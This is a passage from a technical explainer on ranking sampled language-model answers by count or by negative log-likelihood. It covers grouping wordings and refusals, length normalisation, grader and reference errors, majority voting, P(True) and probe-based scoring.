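A common error is to add a string's likelihood once for every sample in which it appears. This counts probability twice, because likely strings also appear more often. Suppose 100 samples of the Olympic question match the probabilities exactly. Lyon gets 24 × 0.24 = 5.76, and Paris gets 22 × 0.22 + 10 × 0.10 + 4 × 0.04 = 6.00, so Paris's lead of 36 to 24 shrinks almost to a tie. If "Paris" had 0.20 and "Paris, France" had 0.12, the group would still total 0.36, but Lyon would win by 5.76 to 5.60. On average, the error is equivalent to squaring each string's probability before adding, which favours answers with one dominant wording.

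It is easy to count a repeated response's probability more than once when following published formulas. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), for example, describes summing the probabilities of all the sampled responses in a group and dividing by the total over all samples, which is correct only if the software removes duplicates first. Using the share of samples in each group avoids the problem because it doesn't involve likelihoods. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) uses this share to estimate group probabilities for ordinary samples.

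Summing the likelihoods of an answer's sampled wordings leaves out any wording that never came up. For a name with three or four common forms, little is missing, and the sum is more precise than the share of samples that give the answer. When the model replies in whole sentences, almost every sample may be a new string with a tiny likelihood, and the share is then the better estimate.

### Numbers, places and names

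Grouping assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes. Matching numbers within a tolerance breaks this rule. With a tolerance of 5%, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 doesn't match 108, so the groups can depend on the order in which the software reads the samples. One fix is to start with the most frequent number, group it with every number within the tolerance, and repeat with the numbers that remain.

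The right margin depends on the quantity. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), Google's revised version of SimpleQA, generally requires an exact match for counts up to 50, and allows about 1% for quantities from 51 to 10,000 and about 5% above that. Years need an exact match despite their size, because a 1% margin around 1869 would merge every answer on the Suez list. It's best to convert dates to one format and compare only the parts the question asks for.

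Answers at different levels of detail are harder to group. If a model says "Paris", "Lyon" and "France" when asked where someone was born, "France" is compatible with both cities, and no division into groups is quite right. Requiring answers to imply each other keeps all three apart, since Paris implies France but not the reverse. Requiring implication in only one direction could put Paris and Lyon together, because both imply France. It is better to avoid the problem by making the question specify the level of detail. Wei and colleagues give the example of where Barack and Michelle Obama met, which could be Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin, so SimpleQA questions had to specify "which city" or "which company". Extra detail that the question already implies is harmless, so "San Francisco" and "San Francisco, California" can share a group.

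The opposite problem arises when two people have the same name. "George Bush" may mean the father or the son, and every method based on strings will merge them. A question about who was president in 2003 makes clear which one is meant. When the question doesn't make this clear, the prompt should ask for a middle name or a year of birth.

Some replies name two answers. The grading rules of Haas and colleagues also work for grouping these replies. A reply that eventually commits to one candidate is grouped under that answer, and one that never commits counts as no attempt. Counting a reply in both groups would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

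### Refusals

A fixed rule should group replies such as "I don't know" and "I couldn't find that information" before any other comparison. Otherwise, 60 refusals in 60 different wordings look like disagreement about the fact. The group isn't a candidate answer, because the share of replies that are refusals doesn't measure the model's confidence in any answer.

Refusals belong in the denominator of an answer's share, because the share estimates how often the model gives that answer. If the model declines in 60 of 100 samples, answers Paris in 30 and answers Lyon in 10, Paris has a share of 30%. Its share of the attempts is 75%, which is also worth reporting, under a separate name. Refusals can create a similar gap in benchmark accuracy. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks each question once, Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly and 54.1% of those it attempted, because it attempted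 only about a third.

### Grading against a reference answer

Grouping compares a model's answers with one another and doesn't require knowing the correct answer, while grading compares each answer with a checked reference. Using grades to form groups would put all the wrong answers together, even when they disagree. It's safer to group first and then grade one answer from each group, which also prevents the grader from passing one wording of an answer and failing another.

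Graders are usually language models too. Wei and colleagues read 300 replies that a ChatGPT grader had marked and disagreed with two of the marks. In another check, a third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers wrong, though 15 of them were right. Those 15 were only about 1.6% of the correct answers, but they made up more than a quarter of the answers marked wrong, because nearly all the answers were correct. Grading mistakes will also make up a large share of the answers marked wrong on questions that a model almost always gets right.

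How strictly answers are matched can matter far more than this. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a model judge with 97.6% precision to recheck over 37,000 answers to image questions that official scoring had marked wrong. On benchmarks with a lot of text in the images, up to half of these answers were acceptable but in a different form.

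The reference answers contain errors as well. In OpenAI's check, 41 answers really didn't match the reference, and 28 of these revealed errors in the dataset, so Wei and colleagues estimate its error rate at about 3%. This assumes that the grader marked no wrong answers as correct. Some questions were ambiguous, and some had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. In other cases, reputable sources disagreed.

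After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions. They then dropped 101 non-numeric questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources, and 44 numeric ones whose sources differed by more than 5%. That is 12% of the questions, which is compatible with OpenAI's 3% because the team's earlier steps had favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a faulty reference answer can make every model appear wrong. They also corrected dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

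They looked for weaknesses in the grader by having it mark each reply ten times at temperature 2 and reading the replies whose marks varied most. The grader had trouble with approximate numbers, correct answers with extra information, claims that the information didn't exist, and soft refusals. They rewrote its instructions and added an acceptable range to each numeric reference answer. The ranges alone raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4, on a measure that combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over those attempted.

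## Sorting by count and sorting by negative log-likelihood

Sorting by count requires only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the question N times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation.
2. Put answers with the same meaning in one group, and refusals in a group of their own.
3. Divide the number of samples in each group by N to get its share.
4. Sort the groups from the highest share to the lowest, and mark any ties.

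Sorting by negative log-likelihood requires the model's token probabilities and uses the samples only to find candidates:

1. List the distinct strings among the samples, plus any others worth scoring, such as a reference answer.
2. For each string, multiply the token probabilities, including the probability of stopping, under exactly the prompt that produced the samples.
3. Add up the likelihoods of the strings in each group.
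4. Take minus the logarithm of each total, and sort from the lowest to the highest.

When an answer has several wordings, their likelihoods should be added before taking the logarithm. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) gives the example of a model asked where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are. Its first token is "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4, after which it always stops. So "vatican" has a likelihood of 0.48 (NLL 0.73) and "vatican city" has 0.32 (NLL 1.14). Together they have a probability of 0.80 and an NLL of 0.22. Adding the two NLLs would instead give 1.87, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, and an answer would rank lower the more wordings it had.

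The same example shows how to detect a missing stopping probability. If the stopping probability is left out, "vatican" gets 0.8 and "vatican city" still gets 0.32. These add up to 1.12, but the probabilities of two different complete answers can't total more than 1.

### Why the two orders differ

Sorting by count and sorting by negative log-likelihood should give the same order if the model answers directly, the samples are independent draws at temperature 1 with no cut-off, each group includes every wording of its answer, and N is very large. Each group's share of the samples then approaches its total likelihood, and taking the negative logarithm only reverses the direction of the sort. Real lists rarely meet all of these conditions.

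Having too few samples mostly affects the order of answers lower in the list. In the Suez example, 1866 has probability 0.12 and 1870 has 0.10. With 100 samples, these two are in the wrong order in about 30% of lists and tied in another 8%. Ordering them correctly 95% of the time takes roughly 1,500 samples, compared with about 400 for the top two answers.

With only 10 samples, ties are common. A list might contain 1859 three times, 1869 and 1867 twice each, and 1870, 1866 and 1854 once each. The counts can't separate the last three, but the NLLs rank them 1866, 1870, 1854. Software often breaks such ties silently. Python's standard counter, for instance, lists tied answers in the order they first appeared, so if answers tie for first place, the one chosen can depend on which sample came back first. If every answer appears only once, the counts give no ranking.

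When a script doesn't merge the different wordings of an answer, that answer ranks lower on both lists, as happened with Paris and Lyon. The two rankings disagree when the script merges wordings for one list but not the other. For example, it might count all 36 samples whose answer is Paris in any wording, but use the likelihood of only the exact string "Paris", which is 0.22, below Lyon's 0.24.

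A sampling temperature other than 1 can also change the order of the counts, as it did with 1867 and 1859 in the Suez example, and drawing more samples doesn't correct this. Some serving software can report token probabilities either before or after applying the temperature. You can find out which by requesting the first token of the same answer at two temperatures. If the reported probabilities change, they already include the temperature.

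### The effect of length

A one-token answer with probability 0.20 has an NLL of 1.61, and a four-token answer with probability 0.05 has an NLL of 3.00. The short answer ranks first by NLL and should also appear four times as often in the samples. Length normalisation replaces the likelihood with the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is P(a|q)^(1/n) for an answer of n tokens. The short answer's score stays at 0.20, but the long answer's score rises to 0.05^(1/4), or 0.47. The long answer now ranks first because its tokens are more predictable on average, even though the whole answer is less likely.

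Normalising therefore breaks the link between likelihood and count, but it can still be useful when the model replies in sentences. Suppose one reply is "1859" and another is "The Suez Canal opened to ships in November 1869." The sentence has a very low likelihood, mostly because the model could have phrased it in many other ways, which is unrelated to uncertainty about the year. Ranking by plain NLL would put almost any bare year above it. Dividing by length removes much of this penalty, though extracting the year from each reply and grouping the years removes it more reliably. Once the answers are bare names or years in complete groups, there is little reason to normalise.

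The drawback of normalising by length is that predictable extra tokens raise the average. Suppose a model is asked to name a country and answers "Angola", a single token, with probability 0.60. It starts "Democratic Republic of the Congo" with probability 0.10, after which the other four tokens are almost certain. The longer name gets a normalised score of 0.10^(1/5), or 0.63, and ranks above Angola at 0.60, although it would appear in only about 10 of 100 samples and Angola in about 60. Padding an answer has the same effect, so one that starts with a 10% token and continues with nine nearly certain ones scores 0.79.

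Normalised scores also don't behave like probabilities, because they can add up to more than 1. In the Vatican example, they are 0.80 and 0.57 without the stopping token, a total of 1.37. Adding them up within groups would therefore favour answers just for having more wordings. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested one consequence on 500 TriviaQA questions. They measured uncertainty by estimating the probability of all unseen answers, which they calculated as one minus the total for the answers already seen. This worked about as well as a standard measure with ordinary likelihoods, but with normalised ones it got worse as they drew more samples.

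The choice of which tokens to count can also change the order. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) leaves the stopping token out of the geometric mean. A one-token answer with probability 0.35 then scores 0.35 and ranks below the four-token answer with probability 0.05, which scores 0.47. If the stopping token is included and has probability 1 in both cases, the short answer scores 0.59 and ranks above the longer one, which scores 0.55.

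Readers also have to check what a paper means by "perplexity", which textbooks define as one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* uses the word for the geometric mean itself. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses it for the average NLL per token, and Zhou and colleagues use it for the probability of a whole output. For the answer 1869, these three values are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.30. Of the three, only the average NLL should be sorted from lowest to highest.

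### When the most probable output is useless

Translation researchers found an extreme form of the length effect. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that always finds a translation model's single most probable output. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so the search can abandon a partial translation as soon as it becomes less probable than the best finished one. They used it to translate 2,169 English sentences into German. The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

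A model can give an empty translation a higher probability than a good one because a long text loses a little probability at every token. If each token of a 40-token translation has probability 0.9, the whole translation has a probability of about 1.5%, which is lower than a 2% chance of stopping immediately. Ordinary beam search produced good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output for more than half of the sentences. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while exact search, which always finds the most probable output, scored 2.1.

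Forbidding very short outputs didn't solve the problem, because many translations were then only 30–50% as long as the original. Length normalisation worked better. On about half of the test sentences, it raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, close to the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne still conclude that it doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model.

Whether the most probable string is a bad answer depends on the task. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, studied models that produce the inflected forms of single words, such as "ran" from "run". The empty string was almost never the most probable output, and greedy decoding often found the output that was most probable. A name or a year is closer to a single word than to a 40-token sentence, so the answer with the lowest NLL will probably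 be sensible. If the model replies in sentences, the string with the lowest NLL could be a fragment or a short refusal and is worth checking.

### When the model thinks before it answers

Many models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they give an answer. The overall likelihood of the answer is then an average over all the chains r that the model might have written:

P(a|q) = Σ P(r|q) × P(a|q, r)

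The token probabilities of the final answer in a single reply give only P(a|q, r), the likelihood of the answer given the question and that reply's reasoning chain. This is usually close to 1, because the chain has already reached an answer and the model only has to repeat it.

Suppose 60% of a model's chains reach 1869 as the year the Suez Canal opened, and 40% reach 1859. After each chain, the model writes the year that chain reached with probability 0.99 and the other year with probability 0.01. After a chain that reached 1859, that year has a likelihood of 0.99 and an NLL of 0.01. Averaged over all chains, its likelihood is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99 = 0.402, for an NLL of 0.91. Sorting the answers by likelihood after only one chain would put that chain's year first, with apparent near-certainty, whichever year it was.

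Counting avoids this because each sample draws a new chain and then an answer. A sample therefore ends in 1859 with probability exactly 0.402, the average over chains, and the share of samples that end in 1859 estimates that average directly. *Program-Aided Reasoners (better) Know What They Know* (2023) describes majority voting this way and uses it partly because two of OpenAI's closed models gave no token probabilities.

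If the probabilities are available, one can instead average P(a|q, r) over the sampled chains. The average has the same expected value as the count and slightly less noise. In the Suez example, the standard error falls by only about 2%, because each chain almost completely determines the answer. The reduction is larger when the chains leave the answer uncertain.

Scoring the chain and the answer together doesn't help much either. The most probable complete output often has a short or conventional chain, and few other chains may lead to its answer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on four sets of mathematics problems, the most probable output's answer was right 21.9% of the time on average, compared with 24.8% for the answer chosen by vote.

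### The height of Mount Bartle Frere

Mount Bartle Frere is the highest mountain in Queensland, Australia. Its published height used to be 1,622 metres, but a 2016 survey with GPS equipment found that it was 1,611. Some government websites still gave the old figure more than eight years later. *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, received the prompt "The height of Mount Bartle Frere, in metres, is" 500 times at temperature 1. The model wrote "1", then a comma, then either "611" or "622". The test also recorded the probabilities of those last tokens:

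| Height | Count | Share | Token probability | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,611 m | 494 | 98.8% | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| 1,622 m | 6 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 4.96 |

The two orders agree, and the counts are consistent with the probabilities. At a probability of 0.7%, the old figure of 1,622 would appear 3.5 times on average in 500 runs, with about a 14% chance of six or more appearances. At temperature 0.5, it would appear about once in 20,000 runs, so a list of 500 answers would almost certainly not include it.

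GPT-4o wrote the height inside a full sentence, so the 99.3% is the probability of "611" after one particular opening, which isn't quite the likelihood of the answer. The count covers every opening the model might use, just as it covers every chain of thought. The close match between the two suggests that the opening made little difference here.

However, when the prompt began with the sentence "There is $1,622 in my bank account.", the probability of "622" rose to 67.9% and that of "611" fell to 32.1%. A list made with that prompt would rank the outdated height first, whether sorted by count or by likelihood. A ranking therefore applies only to the prompt that produced it, and likelihoods from one prompt can't fairly be compared with counts from another.

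Neither method shows which figure is current. The model presumably learned both heights from its training text, and both methods measure how likely the model is to produce each one. A grader with a reference answer from before the survey would also mark the correct height wrong. Questions about quantities that may be remeasured should specify a date or a source.

### Combining count with other scores

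When a model gives short answers directly, combining count with likelihood adds very little, because both estimate the same probabilities. Combining count with a second score helps when that score contains different information, such as the model's judgement of its own answer.

Zhou and colleagues combine the two for reasoning tasks by adding up the probabilities of all the distinct outputs that end in the same answer. Suppose an answer has total probability p, spread evenly over k possible outputs. After n samples, the sum misses p(1 − p/k)^n on average. For a short answer with three equally likely wordings and p = 0.36, the sum misses almost nothing after 100 samples. But if a million equally likely reasoning chains could lead to the same answer, 100 samples would capture only about 0.004% of its probability. The sum then no longer estimates how probable the answer is. Each chain's average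 contribution is proportional to its squared probability, so a few likely chains can dominate the sum.

To reduce this problem, their full method, RPC, first discards outputs with unusually low probability. RPC averaged 26.1% accuracy on the four mathematics sets, compared with 24.8% for the vote, but about two-thirds of the gain came from one set. With DeepSeekMath-RL 7B, another model of the same size, accuracy rose by no more than 0.6 percentage points on any set.

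In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weight each vote in proportion to exp(c/T), where c is a confidence score and T is a setting of the vote, unrelated to the sampling temperature. With a very large T, all votes count equally and the method becomes ordinary counting. As T approaches zero, the most confident sample decides the result. Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned T separately for each model and each kind of score.

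They tried several scores with nine models on reasoning benchmarks. Ten samples weighted by the length-normalised likelihood of the whole reply were as accurate as about 15 ordinary votes. Ten weighted by P(True) matched about 19. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to the token "1" when prompted to mark its own reply 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Weighting the same 10 samples improved accuracy only slightly, by 0.8% with likelihood and 1.1% with P(True) in relative terms.

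A well-calibrated score can be useless for ranking answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they never distinguish between two answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore measured how often a correct reply scored higher than an incorrect reply to the same question. The correct reply scored higher in 62.3% of pairs with P(True) and 59.0% with normalised likelihood. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave only 52.2%, although this method had the lowest calibration error of all.

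P(True) needs the probability of only one token, but some services don't provide even that. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* includes a version in which the model checks an answer several times and the share of "True" replies replaces the token's probability. It also includes a vote weighted by the confidence the model states for each answer.

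Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, train a small program called RISC to rank the candidate answers. It looks at five features of each answer:

- its length in characters
- its count, divided by the count of the most frequent answer
- how far its meaning is from the average meaning of all the samples
- how far the least relevant step in its reasoning strays from the rest
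- how many intermediate points its chains of thought have in common

RISC doesn't use likelihoods. Marina and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote brief reasoning before each answer. They drew up to 99 samples per question at temperature 0.9. On PopQA, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, RISC with 18 samples was more accurate than a vote with 99. With 99 samples each, RISC's accuracy was 6.8% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 30% to about 32%. The relative gain was 8.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, and 3.6% on mathematics problems. RISC was also more accurate than the P(True)-weighted vote at most sample counts.

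On the two factual sets, removing the answer's length or its distance from the average meaning hurt the results most. "Paris, France" is close in meaning to "Paris", so the distance may partly make up for votes split between wordings, and careful grouping might achieve some of the same gain. Length may have helped partly because the grading accepted any answer that contained the reference. RISC also needs training questions with known answers. A version trained on one factual set worked fairly well on the other, but did much worse on mathematics. Even with training, RISC often missed a correct answer that was among the samples.

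Marina and colleagues also tested ReASC, another 2026 method, which uses confidence to decide when to stop sampling. It accepts the first answer immediately if the confidence is high enough. Otherwise it keeps sampling, and each sample adds

max(1, exp(λ(s − μ)/σ))

votes to its answer, where s is the sample's confidence, μ and σ are the mean and spread of confidence in earlier calibration data, and λ controls how much confidence matters. With λ = 1, a sample one σ above the mean counts as 2.7 votes, while one below the mean still counts as a full vote. Sampling stops when the leader is far enough ahead of the runner-up. A lead of eight votes to two, for example, gives a 97% probability that the leader is really the more common of the two.

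### Which models return log-probabilities

Sorting by likelihood is impossible with many current commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities or set the temperature only when a model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so their answers can only be sorted by count. The restriction predates GPT-6. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an error message that rejects requests for log-probabilities from reasoning models in the GPT-5 series, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1.

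Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a service that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The service ignores requests for log-probabilities and caps temperature at 1. Claude 4.7 and later models reject temperatures below 1 and keep top-p at 0.99, which discards only the least likely tokens. These settings suit counting well, but thinking is on by default in Claude 5 models, so the counts cover answers reached through many different chains of thought.

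Google added log-probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*) but later removed them from newer models. When J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*), the reply was that Gemini 3.x models no longer return them, by design. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*) reported that they had stopped working on Gemini 2.5 as well.

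People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware can get the probabilities directly. *Add scores output from TGI* explains how to do this with TGI, Hugging Face's serving software. One setting returns the log-probability of every token the model generates, which is enough to score the sampled answers. To score an answer the model never generated, such as "Volvo Buses", the user must put it in the prompt after the question and turn on a separate option that returns log-probabilities for the prompt's tokens.

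## How much accuracy improves when the top-ranked answer is chosen

With enough samples, the most frequent answer is almost certain to be the model's most probable one. Dufour and colleagues point out that voting is then right on every question whose most probable answer is right, though it is wrong on all the others.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to three questions with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05, and a wrong answer is more likely than the right one on the last two. A single random sample is right 32% of the time on average. A vote among many samples is right only on the first question, for an average of 33%. Voting raises accuracy by 40 points on the first question but lowers it by 30 and 5 points on the other two, so the average barely changes.

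How much voting helps depends on how the wrong answers are spread. If the wrong answers to the 0.3 question were split among several alternatives, as on the Suez list, voting would score 67% on the three questions. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting makes no difference.

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out what happens between one vote and very many when a question has two possible answers. If the right answer has probability q, going from 2n + 1 votes to 2n + 3 changes the chance of a correct result by

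C(2n+1, n+1) × [q(1 − q)]^(n+1) × (2q − 1)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. Two extra votes can change the result only if the earlier votes were split as evenly as possible. The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative when it is below, so extra votes always push a given question in the same direction. Questions with q near one half keep moving for longest.

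Average accuracy can therefore rise and then fall as votes are added, so an improvement measured with five votes may not last with a hundred. In one of Liu's examples, q is 0.8 for 60% of the questions and 0.3 for the other 40%. Accuracy is 60% with one vote, 63% with five, and 60% again with a very large number. The questions at 0.8 improve mostly with the first few votes, while those at 0.3 keep getting worse. Liu cites a real case from 2024, in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as Chen and colleagues added votes.

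### Voting on reasoning tasks

Voting became popular through work on reasoning. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, showed four models a few worked examples, drew 40 replies to each question, each with written reasoning, and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require combining several facts, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

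These improvements are over greedy decoding, which produces only one chain of reasoning, so a mistake anywhere in that chain can make the answer wrong. Other chains may avoid the mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest that correct chains tend to reach the same final answer, even when their steps differ, while faulty chains are less likely to reach the same answer as each other.

They also compared voting with picking the single most likely sample. Using a version of GPT-3, they drew the same number of replies for both methods. Picking the reply with the highest log-probability improved accuracy, but by much less than voting did. In a related test, they weighted PaLM's votes by likelihood:

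| Method on GSM8K | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 56.5% |
| Votes weighted by the likelihood of the whole reply | 59.9% |
| Votes weighted by length-normalised likelihood | 74.1% |
| Unweighted votes | 74.4% |

The likelihoods of long replies can differ by enormous factors, so when votes are weighted by plain likelihood, one or two replies probably decide the result in most cases. The length-normalised scores were close together, so weighting by them is almost the same as counting. Wang and colleagues take this closeness as a sign that the model can't distinguish its correct solutions from its wrong ones well.

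Searching harder for a probable reply could lower accuracy. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the 20-billion-parameter model UL2 was right 16.1% of the time with the top reply from a ten-beam search, 23.6% with greedy decoding, and 25.3% with a vote among ten samples.

Recalling a name or a date is different because the model can answer directly, without a chain of reasoning that might go wrong. Short outputs may also benefit less from voting. When Wang and colleagues had the 137-billion-parameter model LaMDA write bare equations instead of sentences, voting raised its accuracy only from 5.0% to 6.5%. They attribute the small gain to the shorter text, which leaves less room for variety.

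When PaLM had to answer from memory, voting raised its accuracy from 74.2% to 78.4% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA. But PaLM reasoned in writing before it answered, so different samples could bring up different facts. For instance, the greedy reply to a StrategyQA question wrongly gave Albany, Georgia, as the largest US city called Albany. One sampled reply correctly gave Albany, New York. Another reached the same conclusion after listing the two cities' populations, although its figures weren't quite right.

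### Voting on facts recalled directly

Gekhman and colleagues provide the most detailed test of ranking when a model answers from memory without reasoning first. They used about 1,700 questions of four kinds, based on Wikidata, a public database of facts: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, and which record label represents a musician. They chose these because the answers are hard to guess and can usually be given correctly at only one level of detail. They removed questions that contained their own answer or had more than one reference answer.

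The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, drawing 1,000 samples at temperature 1 plus one greedy answer for each question. A larger model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the answers. They checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated that it was right more than 99.7% of the time. Exact matching would have missed 60% to 81% of the correct answers, depending on the type of question.

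The table shows how often each method chose a correct answer. The probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal calculations, and the perfect selector chooses a correct answer whenever the list contains one.

| Method of choosing | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | 16.4% | 12.3% | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
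| Highest count | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
| Perfect selector | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Voting was 8.7 points more accurate than a random sample, but only 0.8 points more accurate than the greedy answer. A random sample can be wrong even when the model's most probable answer is right. If the right answer has probability 0.6, a random sample is right 60% of the time, while voting selects the right answer almost every time. Greedy decoding usually selects it too, with a single request. For short answers, the greedy answer is normally the most probable one, so voting and greedy decoding seldom disagree.

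They disagree when the most probable opening doesn't lead to the most probable answer, as in the variant of the Suez example where greedy decoding gives 1869 although 1859 is more probable. Such cases probably explain most of the small improvement over greedy decoding. Voting brought no improvement for Gemma, which also had the largest difference between a random sample and the greedy answer. This suggests that Gemma spreads its probability over many answers, but that greedy decoding doesn't often choose the wrong one.

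Choosing by likelihood was about as accurate as choosing by count, as expected, since both estimate the same probabilities. In Wang and colleagues' reasoning tests, picking the most likely sample did much worse than choosing the most common answer because each likelihood covered a whole chain of reasoning as well as the answer. Direct answers contain no reasoning that could distort the ranking.

A developer who can set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding) has little reason to generate 1,000 samples of a short factual answer. Voting is more useful when a service allows only random sampling, because it provides most of the accuracy improvement that greedy decoding would have given.

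Voting may also improve accuracy less for larger models. On TriviaQA, Oh and Lee compared a single reply with a vote among ten. Voting added 10.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 for Qwen3 8B, but only 1.1 for Llama 3.3 70B. The two larger gains look more like gains over a random sample than over a greedy answer. Most of the 70B model's random replies were already in the largest answer group, so voting could change the answer at most 8.3% of the time, compared with 25.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

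### Ranking by P(True) and by a probe

The perfect selector was right twice as often as any practical method, so Gekhman and colleagues looked for scores that might contain more information than likelihood. One was P(True), which they measured as the probability of "A" when the model must label a proposed answer A (correct) or B (incorrect). An answer can be hard for a model to produce but easy for it to recognise, and P(True) tests recognition.

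The other was the probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from a model's hidden state whether an answer is correct. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer computes as the model reads text. Gekhman and colleagues had each model read a question followed by an answer, trained one probe for each layer, and kept the one that did best on about 200 separate questions.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each correct answer with a wrong one sampled at temperature 2. In a random mix of the model's answers, most correct ones would have come from questions the model usually gets right, and most wrong ones from questions it usually gets wrong. The probe could then have learned to recognise the easier questions instead of correct answers, which is useless for ranking several answers to the same question.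 The researchers also removed training questions that would give away facts from the test.

The researchers compared the scores by the fraction of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher, which they call K. A tie counts as a failure. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so one grading mistake can flip it. The researchers added the reference answer to the list before calculating K for the 64% of questions where it never appeared among the samples. They left out the roughly 8% of questions for which every sample was correct, because those have no pairs to compare.

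The Volvo B58 question shows how the scores can differ. These are Gemma's scores for each answer:

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
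| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Length normalisation makes the ranking worse by moving "BMW Group" just above "Volvo". P(True) scores "Volvo Buses" highly but gives "BMW Group" the same score, and it also ranks "BMW" above "Volvo". Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but its probabilities are too low. It gives "Volvo Buses" a probability of only 0.465 of being correct, and a rule that accepted answers above 0.5 would reject every answer on the list.

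Over the whole dataset, the probe had a higher average K than any other score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. P(True) always came second. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s in relative terms, but the difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge, meaning that the model's hidden states contain information about the right answer that its output probabilities don't reflect.

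But the probe was trained on 2,000 questions with known answers, while the other scores had no training. That training may explain some of the difference, although the test questions were about different facts.

The probe chose the right answer only 1.4 points more often than likelihood did. This is probably mainly because K includes reference answers that the researchers added by hand, while the probe and likelihood can choose only from the sampled answers. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the list, the probe's accuracy rose from 23.7% to 32.0%. This shows that part of the problem is in producing candidates rather than ranking them, though it isn't a usable method because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

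### Right answers that 1,000 samples never produced

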